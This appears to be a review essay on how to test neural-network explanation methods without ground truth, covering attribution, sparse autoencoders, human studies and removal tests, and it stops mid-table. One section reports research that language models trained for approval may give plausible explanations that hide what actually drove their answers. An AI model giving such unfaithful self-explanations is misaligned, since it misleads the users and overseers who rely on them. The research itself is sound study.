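# Testing explanations of neural networks when the correct explanation is unknown

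## What an explanation of a neural network is, and why its correctness is hard to check

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. An input, such as a photograph or a sentence, passes through a series of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the last layer gives the output, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. The intermediate lists are called activations. An engineer can print every weight and activation and still be unable to explain in understandable terms why the network labeled a particular photograph "horse".

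Interpretability researchers try to explain neural networks, using tools called explainers. An explainer takes in a trained model, often together with one input, and returns an explanation of what the model does. Many explainers return an attribution, which scores each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, by its importance to one output.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses an explainer that scores each part of a network's input. One of the networks grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from a photograph of the retina. For one photograph, the explainer gave high scores to pixels in a few spots that looked like lesions. Another network sorts questions by the type of answer they call for. It classed "how many townships have a population above 50?" as a question about a number, and the explainer gave high scores to "how many". On a question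 about the basketball player Charles Oakley, the explainer marked the word "charles" as a trigger for the class of yes-or-no questions. This is odd, and it is not obvious whether the fault lies in the network or the explainer.

### The main explainers

Gradient attribution measures how much the output would change if one pixel changed very slightly. In a model that only adds up weighted pixels, the weight of a pixel is its importance. Deep networks are not so simple, so Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximated the network by a linear function in the neighbourhood of the image $I_0$, with weights

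$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

where $S_c$ is the score for class $c$. The sizes of these derivatives, drawn as a picture, form a saliency map.

Integrated Gradients is Sundararajan and colleagues' answer to a weakness of the plain gradient. They consider the one-variable network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU is a standard operation that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is therefore zero, and the only input gets no credit for the output. Integrated Gradients instead adds up the gradients along a straight line from a reference point $x'$ to the input $x$:

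$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The reference point, such as a black image or a vector of zeros for text, represents the absence of signal. In the one-variable case, with reference point 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the attribution is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$. This equals the change in the output. With more variables, too, the attributions always add up to the change in the output, $F(x) - F(x')$.

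*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced Guided Backprop, which alters the gradient as it passes back through the network. At each ReLU, it sets a value to zero if the unit's activation was negative on the forward pass or its contribution is negative on the backward pass. The resulting pictures tend to be sharp. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) compares this rule with similar ones.

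SmoothGrad deals with speckle. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, observed that the gradient can swing widely between two images that look identical to a person. They therefore add random noise to the image $n$ times, compute a gradient map $M_c$ for each copy and take the average:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)\big)$$

Beyond about 50 copies they saw little further change.

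Other explainers work on the activations inside the network. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) studies linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from one layer's activations. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, but later layers may not use it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector $a$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

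$$a \approx b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a fixed offset, the $d_i$ are the directions, and the $z_i$ are their strengths, all but a few of which are zero for any one input. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. Researchers read the passages in which a latent is active and describe what the passages have in common. In October 2023 the AI company Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on its Transformer Circuits Thread. The paper describes the many interpretable features that an SAE extracted from a small language model.

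Explanations can also be written as sentences, such as a one-line description of an SAE latent by a person or a language model. Some systems now describe a whole activation vector at once. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two language models. One turns an activation into text, the other turns the text back into an activation, and training rewards the pair when the result is close to the original. The text is easy to read, but according to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), it contains verifiably false statements about the input, at a rate that does not fall with training. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training goal permits this because a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and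 still describe it wrongly.

### Why there is no answer key

Researchers can test an image classifier against the labels that come with its test photographs, but no dataset lists what a particular network relied on. *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, a textbook chapter, states that real-world data contain no ground truth (known correct answers) for explanations, and that simulation can at best produce something resembling it. To supply the correct answers, researchers would already have to know what mattered to the model, and then they would not need the explanation method.

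Every weight in a neural network can be inspected, and in one sense the complete computation is the truth about the network. But that computation takes millions or billions of arithmetic steps, and an explanation is useful because it leaves out nearly all of them. The correct explanation is unknown because nobody has an independent way to tell whether a given short explanation kept the right parts.

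Smilkov and colleagues met this problem when a gradient map for a photograph of a gazelle showed bright pixels scattered seemingly at random. The network may have depended on those pixels, or the gradient may have been a poor measure of importance. They had no ground truth, so they compared explainers by eye, checking whether the highlights fell on the object and moved to the right object when the class changed. SmoothGrad did well in this comparison, but the comparison only tested how sensible the maps looked.

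An obvious test is to blank out the pixels with high scores and see whether the output drops. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the output could drop simply because the altered image looks like nothing in the training data. They report that none of the empirical tests they could think of separated errors caused by the altered data, the model and the explanation method. For example, they took the attribution to the word "charles" as a sign of a fault in the network. They may well have been right, but the attribution alone cannot show whether the fault was in the network or the explanation method.

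An explanation in words can also be plausible without being known to be true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, calls "the text is about dogs" a plausible explanation of the activations for a passage on greyhounds. The post avoids the word "true" because its authors have no ground truth about the underlying computation.

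### Three things that people call ground truth

Part of the confusion in this literature comes from the term "ground truth", which may mean the features that the model uses, the features that carry information about the right answer in the data, or the features that a human annotator would point to. These often coincide, so it is easy to overlook which set a test has measured.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers that both recognised horses well but relied on different evidence. One was a deep neural network and the other a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of image model. On a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, an attribution method highlighted the horse and rider for the deep network. For the Fisher vector classifier, it highlighted the lower left corner, where about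 a fifth of the horse photographs carried a tag naming their source. No one had noticed the tags. To check the finding, the researchers cut the tag out of the images, and the Fisher vector classifier's horse score fell sharply while the deep network's hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

The Fisher vector classifier therefore relies mainly on the tag in such a photograph, although both the tag and the horse are informative in the data. An annotator would draw a box around the horse. Scoring explainers against that box would give full marks to one that highlights the horse, even though that misdescribes the classifier, and would reject one that correctly highlights the tag. Scoring them against whatever is informative in the data would fail for the deep network, because the tag would count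 as a correct answer for a model that almost ignores it.

A model can also need a feature that has no relation to the right answer. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) give a small example in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. The answer $z$ is either 1 or −1. The first input is the answer plus noise, $x_1 = z + \eta$, and the second is the noise alone, $x_2 = \eta$. On its own, $x_2$ contains no information about $z$. Yet a model with weights $(1, -1)$ uses it to cancel the noise in $x_1$ and computes $z + \eta - \eta = z$ exactly. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A disease may depend on blood pressure and not on age, but normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model needs the patient's age to correct the reading.

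Gradient attribution, Integrated Gradients and several other popular explainers give the suppressor a nonzero score. Haufe and colleagues treat this as a failure, since a doctor who sees "age" highlighted will conclude that age is related to the disease. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) likewise requires a feature to have a statistical link to the target before it can be called important. As a description of what the model computes, though, the score is right, because changing $x_2$ while holding $x_1$ fixed changes the output. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, take this second view and say that most evaluations do too. They hold that an explanation should report what influenced the prediction, even where the model has learned something spurious.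 Haufe and colleagues are surely right about the doctor, but in their example a true statement about a model leads to a false belief about medicine, and a test of explainers has to distinguish the two.

### Fidelity and meaningfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes fidelity, which it calls faithfulness, from plausibility, and much of the later work relies on this distinction. Fidelity is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation is meaningful if people can understand it and find it sensible. An explanation can have fidelity without plausibility, or the reverse. For example, a text generator that has learned to imitate human-written reasons will produce sensible reasons for a classifier's decisions, but those reasons may have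 nothing to do with the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who believes such an explanation for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They suggest that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this situation.

They say nobody should measure fidelity by asking people how good an explanation is. People cannot judge whether an explanation is true to the model, because if they understood the model they would not need an explanation. For the same reason, they cannot write correct explanations to use as an answer key. They would describe what a model ought to do, but an explanation method also has to explain the model's mistakes.

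An explanation can help people do better work even if it is incorrect. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, though every highlight is false. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) therefore lists utility, or whether an explanation helps its user reach a goal, as a quality separate from fidelity and plausibility.

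Jacovi and Goldberg's argument is strong against judging explanations by how they look. It is weaker when people use an explanation to predict the model's output on a given input, because their predictions can be checked against the model's real output. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves list this design among the approaches to fidelity.

They also object to treating fidelity as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation shorter than the full computation loses information, so it will be wrong on some inputs, and a critic who searches will find one of them. They would rather ask how faithful an explainer is for particular models, tasks and inputs.

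Researchers still have no agreed scale for those degrees. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, suppose a classifier answers "horse" if it detects a horse or a tag, and an explanation of its answer for an image containing both names only the tag. The answer stays the same when everything except the tag is deleted, which makes the explanation look complete. But it also stays the same when only the tag is deleted, which makes the tag look irrelevant. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general demand for fidelity leaves choices open, and that testers must justify those choices by the test's purpose, such as providing the reasons that American lenders must give rejected applicants.

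Researchers have nonetheless found ways to test explainers without a full answer key:

- Studies with people measure whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's outputs or do a task, and whether people can tell a true explanation from a false one.
- Removal tests delete the inputs that an explainer ranks highest and compare the damage with that from deleting inputs at random.
- Tests on randomised networks replace learned weights with random ones and check whether the explanation changes.
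- A similar comparison for SAEs sets a trained SAE beside versions in which some part is random.
- Proofs establish conditions under which an explanation cannot beat a guess about the model's behaviour.
- Edge cases and purpose-built networks are so simple, or so fully specified, that the correct explanation follows from the construction.
- With planted cues, researchers train a model to rely on a feature of their choosing and see whether the explainer finds it.
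- In tests with hidden behaviours, one group trains an unusual behaviour into a model and an investigator has to discover what it is.

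## Studies with people: explanations that make sense and explanations that are true to the model

Researchers who show explanations to people can measure whether the people like an explanation, whether it helps them predict the model's output, or whether it helps them make a better decision. These measures can give different results. Suppose an explainer wrongly highlights the horse for the image classifier that recognised horses by a source tag in the corner of the photograph. Most people would find that explanation sensible, but they would wrongly expect the classifier's horse score to stay high after someone cuts the tag away. If their task were to find the horse in a cluttered photograph, though, the highlight would help.

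Only the prediction task compares people's beliefs about the model with what the model does. But a person can often predict an accurate model's output by working out the right answer and assuming that the model will give the same one, so a good experiment has to rule out this strategy.

### Predicting the model's output

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) measured simulatability, which is how well someone given an explanation can predict a model's outputs on new inputs. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and they made 2,166 predictions. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

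In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the model's output and predicted its output on an altered version of the input, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. Hase and Bansal never explained the inputs on which they tested the students, because many explanations reveal the model's output. They also used equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, so a student who always gave the correct answer instead of predicting the model's would do no better than chance.

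Few of the five explainers helped. Hase and Bansal report 20 comparisons, split by type of data and type of test. Only two passed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and chance alone would produce about one. LIME, which fits a small linear model to a network's behaviour around one input, raised accuracy on the income table by 11.3 percentage points, from an average of 70.7% without explanations. A method that shows a similar example, called a prototype, raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points, from an average of 63.1%. Both gains had a margin of error of about 9 points either way.

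The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". A composite of four explainers got some of the highest ratings, yet it improved predictions on the income table by only 0.3 points. Across all the explainers, ratings did not predict accuracy. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. That range allows for a modest link, but it doesn't support using people's ratings of an explanation to measure what they learned from it.

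In one failure, the model judged a review that began "A bittersweet film" as positive. It judged the altered review, which began "A teary film" and had two other words changed, as negative. One explainer, Anchor, had given the word "bittersweet" as a condition that made a positive output very likely. This may have been true, but students could not learn from it what happens when the word is missing. After seeing explanations, students gave only 7 correct responses out of 13.

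Language models can now explain their own answers, but these explanations raise people's confidence in predicting the model much more than their accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted its answer to an altered version of the question. When they also saw GPT-4's explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct answers out of 700. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the altered question, but they misled some people who had guessed correctly without them. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. GPT-4 is now an old model, and 28 people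 are too few to settle whether explanations improve accuracy by two points.

Studies like this are slow and expensive, so many researchers replace the people with a program. Sun trains a second model of the same design to predict the first model's outputs from inputs and explanations, and uses its success to estimate how useful the explanations would be to people. This substitution is risky. Hong and Roth also gave their task to two language models, whose accuracy rose by about 15 and 31 points with explanations. On the items that people had also judged, a language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, when chance would give 50%. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such simulators can bypass the explanation. A language model that can already predict how other language models tend to answer may not need it.

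### Whether fidelity scores predict usefulness

Many researchers rank explainers by automatic fidelity scores and hope that a better score means a more useful explanation. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 1,150 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Filtering out careless participants left about 240 in each of three scenarios, or 30 per condition.

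Participants learned to predict an image classifier's outputs in one of three scenarios. In the first, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it separated two plant families by their leaves, which non-experts can hardly do. In the third, it often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Participants saw five training images with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs on seven new images without explanations, and they did this three times. During training, one group had no explanations, six groups had heatmaps from different explainers, and a control group had heatmaps computed from the image alone. The control matters because any heatmap might make people look harder. Each person saw only one condition, so no one had the advantage of practice that people have in the second round of a before-and-after design.

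The usefulness score is a group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the group without explanations, so a score above 1 means the heatmaps helped.

| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
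| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Control, ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM draws a coarse map from a late layer of the network, and Occlusion covers patches of the image and records how the output changes. With Grad-CAM, people correctly predicted the husky classifier's output 84% of the time in the last session, compared with 63% without explanations. SmoothGrad, which gives cleaner pictures, was the only explainer with a statistically reliable benefit for both the huskies and the leaves, and no explainer helped with the foxes.

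Colin and colleagues then compared usefulness with a common fidelity score based on blanking out the highest-ranked pixels. The two were weakly related, perhaps even negatively, and some of the least useful explainers had some of the best fidelity scores. People may gain little from a more faithful heatmap, or the score may measure fidelity poorly because blanking out pixels produces unnatural images. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities, and it covered only six explainers in each scenario. It does show that researchers cannot replace a human study with this score.

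Their explanation for the fox result is that a heatmap shows which regions the classifier used, but not which features of those regions mattered. If the classifier tells huskies from wolves by the snow, highlighting the snow is enough. If the ears are highlighted on both foxes, people still do not know whether the classifier responds to the shape, size or colour of the ears. In support of this, explainers were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. A heatmap could therefore highlight exactly the right regions and still fail this test.

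### Making better decisions

A decision test measures the benefit that people usually want from an explanation, but it provides less information about the model. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, showed 796 people explanations of two models that predict the price of Airbnb listings, and asked which model would be more accurate in practice. They trained one model on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles, and tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was always the right choice. The explanations were bar charts of how much each feature, such as the number of bedrooms, contributed to the prediction. Some participants saw placebo charts, in which the bars were random numbers.

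Each person made ten choices with one explainer and one version of the data. The dense version had 19 numerical features, and the sparse version had eight more. Ridge and lasso are kinds of linear regression, and SHAP is an explainer that divides a prediction among the input features.

| Explanation | Correct, dense data | Correct, sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Random bars (placebo) | 49.5% | 60.2% |
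| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

People given the placebo should have been right 50% of the time, but on the sparse data they were right 60% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suspect that, with nothing else to go on, they chose whichever model had the lower error on the screen, although the instructions warned against this. That rule gives the right answer in five of the ten dense examples and six of the ten sparse ones, which fits the results closely. SHAP's 69.5% is about 9 points better than the placebo, but without the placebo group it would have looked like a gain of nearly 20 points over guessing.

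Dinu and colleagues did not need an explainer to approximate the ridge model, because its weights are the model, and the chart displayed them. Yet people who saw these charts did worse on the sparse data than people who saw random bars. An explanation can therefore be faithful to a model without being useful, and a poor result in a decision test does not prove that an explanation is false. The researchers say they measured only whether novices can pick the more accurate of two models from a ranked list of features.

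The best recent study of decisions reached a similar result with explanations in prose. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) preregistered their hypotheses and recruited 320 people. Half judged whether a person's income was above a certain level, and half judged whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction, and the others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

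The explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy, although Marusich and colleagues had hypothesized that persuasive ones would lower it. But people followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers found that much of this extra reliance was on wrong predictions, which would explain why people relied on the predictions more without becoming more accurate. The explanations came from a model that was already dated when the study appeared. The researchers generated new ones with later models, found the text similar, and expect similar results, but they did not show the new text to participants.

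Explanations can improve people's decisions when the model that writes them is trained for that purpose. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked people whether short texts were written by a person or an AI. Each text came with hints from a language model about features to look for. Half the texts were AI-written, so guessing would give 50% accuracy, and people reached 51.3% over 21,263 decisions by 2,452 people. The researchers then trained a small network to predict people's decisions from a text and its hints, and rewarded a language model for hints that the network predicted would lead to correct decisions. In a new experiment, people given these hints reached 63.7%, which was 8 to 12 percentage points higher than with hints from other training methods, including one that rewarded hints an AI judge preferred.

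However, the hints describe the text, not how the model reached its conclusion, so they could help the reader a great deal without revealing anything about the model. Shu and colleagues measured a real benefit, but their score does not show whether an explanation is true of a model.

Ratings also cannot replace a test of people's decisions. Shu and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which the design that helped people most received the worst ratings. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), reviewing earlier work, reports that people's impressions of an explanation do not necessarily match its benefit.

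### The trade-off between size and fidelity

People can absorb only a limited amount of information, which limits how faithful a useful explanation can be. For example, suppose a model answers yes if (A and B) or (C and D), where the letters stand for four facts about the input, each independently true half the time. There are 16 equally likely inputs. The model answers yes on 7 and no on 9, because A and B are both true in four inputs, C and D are both true in four, and one input is in both groups.

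| Explanation | Facts it uses | Inputs on which it matches the model |
|---|---|---|
| "Always no" | 0 | 9 of 16 |
| "Yes if A" | 1 | 11 of 16 |
| "Yes if A and B" | 2 | 13 of 16 |
| "Yes if (A and B) or (C and D)" | 4 | 16 of 16 |

The rule "yes if A" is right on 5 of the 8 inputs where A is true and on 6 of the 8 where it is false. "Yes if A and B" is wrong on only three inputs, those where C and D are true but A and B are not both true. No rule that uses just two of the facts does better. Adding a third fact doesn't help, because knowing that C is true isn't useful without knowing D, and the best rule based on A, B and C still matches the model on 13 inputs. Someone who tries to improve the explanation one fact at a time could easily stop at "yes if A and B".

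The explanation matches the model on 13 out of 16 inputs even though it leaves out half of the model's rule. It is wrong every time C and D alone produce the yes. The score also depends on which inputs are common. If C and D were each true only one time in ten, "yes if A and B" would match the same model on more than 99% of inputs. An auditor could not tell from that score that the explanation still fails whenever C and D alone produce the yes.

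This trade-off is weaker for a reader who only wants to understand a single output. When A and B are true, the model answers yes, whatever C and D are. When the model answers no, one false fact from each pair fully explains the answer. Two facts are therefore always enough to explain one answer with perfect accuracy, though the reader will not learn the whole rule from them. The trade-off is also weaker for a reader who already has one word for "A and B" and another for "C and D", because they can keep the full rule in mind as two words joined by "or".

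For some models, though, the trade-off is unavoidable. Four yes-or-no facts allow $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ different rules, and no fixed language has enough short sentences to describe them all exactly, so some rules have only long descriptions. The networks that people train may or may not be like that.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, discusses the claim that faithful explanations must grow more complex as systems do, until they are useless to people. He replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things. He adds that biologists have not given up on understanding those. He concedes that current approaches may fail but is optimistic that researchers can find better ones.

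His reply gives a reason to keep trying, but it does not refute the claim. Full access to a system lets researchers run any experiment they like, which is a real advantage over biology, but it does not make the answer short. A million coin tosses recorded on a disk are also closed and deterministic, and they almost certainly have no summary much shorter than the record itself. The sceptics' argument has a gap too, because a complicated system can have simple answers to particular questions, such as whether a horse classifier relies on a tag.

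The evidence on how much an explanation's size affects people's ability to use it is mixed. Colin and colleagues found that simpler heatmaps were more useful for the huskies, but saw no clear pattern for the leaves. Dinu and colleagues varied the number of features in their charts from 1 to 19 and found no evidence that this affected people's choices. At the extreme, a full list of the network's weights fails as an explanation even if every number is correct, because, as Colin and colleagues point out, it is too complex for anyone to understand.

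### The trade-off between approval and fidelity

A different conflict appears when people choose explanations that they approve of, or train a model to produce them. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, argue that this has happened to language models. These models learn from large amounts of human writing, so they produce human-sounding reasons by default. Many are then trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of response that people prefer. Agarwal and colleagues say that this amounts to rewarding plausibility and could work against fidelity.

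In their example, a model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy. The explanation shown to the doctor lists white blood cell count and serotonin as the basis for the prediction, which sounds medically reasonable. But the model relied on the number of days since the last appointment. The doctor accepts the false explanation, but would have rejected the true one and questioned the prediction.

Suppose that both horse classifiers, the one that relied on the animal and the one that relied on the tag, came with the explanation "because of the animal". A judge who sees only the photograph, the answer and the explanation has to give both the same mark, although the explanation is true of only one. Care and expertise would not help, because the judge sees nothing that distinguishes the two. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) describes this weakness in the training of language models. The reward depends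 on the text alone, so a model can get a higher reward by leaving out what influenced its answer, and the omission is hard to detect.

There is a convincing account of why training for approval should reward false explanations, but little direct measurement of how often it does. Agarwal and colleagues ran no experiment. They cite tests in which a cue planted in the question influenced a model's answer but its explanation did not mention the cue, and a model might do that without any training on human preferences. Shu and colleagues compared training methods and found that training on preferences led to worse decisions than their own method. But the preferences came from an AI judge, and the study measured decisions, not the explanations' fidelity to the model.

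Selection for human approval also happens outside training, for example when a researcher compares several explainers by eye and keeps the one whose pictures look most sensible.

Agarwal and colleagues do not conclude that fidelity should always take priority. They imagine a student who asks a language model for the value of 5!. The model may have memorised the answer, and that would then be the faithful explanation. The student is better served by $5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 120$, because the student wants an explanation of the arithmetic, not of the model. The example shows that people sometimes don't need an explanation of the model, but it gives no reason to accept a false one when they do.

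Unlike the limit on size, this conflict depends on what the training rewards. Cheah (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, turned existing measures of fidelity into a reward and trained language models to disclose what had influenced their answers. The method worked on the kind of influence used in training but carried over only weakly to others. Llama 3.1, trained on random words inserted into a question, also improved somewhat when the inserted phrase revealed the user's opinion. Training in the other direction did not have this effect, and neither did training a second model, Qwen3. Cheah checked whether the models were exploiting the reward and ruled this out. Even so, the models improved mainly at what the measure tested, so any fault in the measure would also affect the explanations.

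### How people read a true explanation

Even an explanation that is literally true and was not trained to win people's approval can leave them with a false belief. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examines text classifiers in which a selector highlights some words and a predictor receives only those words and gives the answer. Researchers had called such highlights faithful by construction, because the predictor provably used nothing else.

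Jacovi and Goldberg describe a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and complains only that it is too short. The selector has learned to associate the word "Iran" with negative reviews, so it classifies the review as negative, but it highlights "disappointed" instead. The predictor sees only that word and answers "negative", but the answer would have changed if the film had been about Hawaii.

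The selector could even encode its decision in its choice of highlights, for example by highlighting commas for one class and full stops for another. To test whether this was possible, the researchers trained a separate classifier on only the positions of the highlights. On a set of news articles with four topics, it recovered the answer 35% to 42% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The positions therefore contained some information about the answer, though this does not prove that the predictor used it.

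People misread these highlights because they interpret them as they would a person's reasons, assuming that the highlighted words are either a fair summary of the text or the evidence behind the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that an explanation must be accurate as its readers will interpret it, but they reject the idea that explanations should therefore aim to be plausible. A person who consults a model wants to understand its decision, and gains nothing from being persuaded that the decision is right. When the model is wrong, a persuasive explanation makes the error more deceptive.

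This complicates the contrast between fidelity and what people find meaningful. Researchers cannot judge whether an explanation is accurate in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense without knowing what people take it to mean, which they can learn only by studying people. Prediction tests are well suited to this. Someone who took "disappointed" to be the whole reason would predict the same answer for a film about Hawaii, but the classifier would give a different one.

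Jacovi and Goldberg propose changing the order of the steps. The predictor first reads the whole text and gives its answer. The selector then picks out some words, and the predictor has to give the same answer from those words alone. The highlight can no longer cause the decision, and a reader who takes it as supporting evidence is correct. The check does not show that the words were the only evidence or the most important. In the review about Iran, "disappointed" might still pass. The method also requires a predictor that can handle text with most of the words missing, so Jacovi and Goldberg trained it partly on randomly highlighted passages.

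## Removal tests: comparing an explainer with a random choice of inputs

Removal tests need no human judges. A researcher deletes the input features that an explainer ranked highest and measures how much worse the model performs. If the explainer found the pixels that an image classifier relies on, deleting them should make the classifier perform much worse, or at least worse than deleting the same number of pixels at random.

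### The deletion test

The simplest version, the deletion test, uses the trained model as it is. Suppose $s(x)$ is the model's score for the answer it gave on input $x$, and an explanation picks out a set of features $R$ as important. Shanklin and colleagues describe two common measures:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}) \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

Here $x^{\setminus R}$ is the input without the important features, and $x^{R}$ is the input with only those features. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a horse score of 0.9. The score falls to 0.2 without the highlighted pixels, and to 0.8 with only those pixels. Comprehensiveness is then 0.7 and sufficiency is 0.1. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

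An image classifier takes a fixed number of values, so testers can't remove a pixel from an image. Instead, they paint it black, grey or an average colour. Sundararajan and colleagues warned that the score may then fall because the altered image is strange, whether or not the replaced pixels mattered.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network loses because images with pixels removed look unfamiliar to it. They used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The network classified 76.68% of the test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining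 10% of the pixels therefore still contained most of the information a classifier needs, and most of the original drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliar appearance of the images. In a deletion test without retraining, almost any explainer would seem to have found important pixels.

### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' solution is to train a new network on the damaged images, so that they are no longer unfamiliar. They call the test ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It has five steps:

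1. Run the explainer on a trained network to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked fraction of pixels with the average value for each colour channel.
3. Train a new network of the same design on the altered training images, starting from random weights.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

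The lower the accuracy, the better the ranking. Hooker and colleagues removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels in images from ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes).

They first tried the test on an artificial problem with 16 inputs, of which only 4 contain information about the answer:

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}, \qquad y = (z > 0)$$

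The answer $y$ depends only on whether $z$ is positive. Only the first four inputs contain $z$, because $\mathbf{a}$ is zero in every other place, and $\eta$ and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ are noise. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and tested the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 uninformative inputs first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were a good one. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until they had removed all the uninformative inputs, 75% of the total, and started removing the informative ones.

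They then tested the real explainers. The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy (in percent) after the top 90% of pixels were removed.

| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food 101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.65 | 84.54 | 76.68 |
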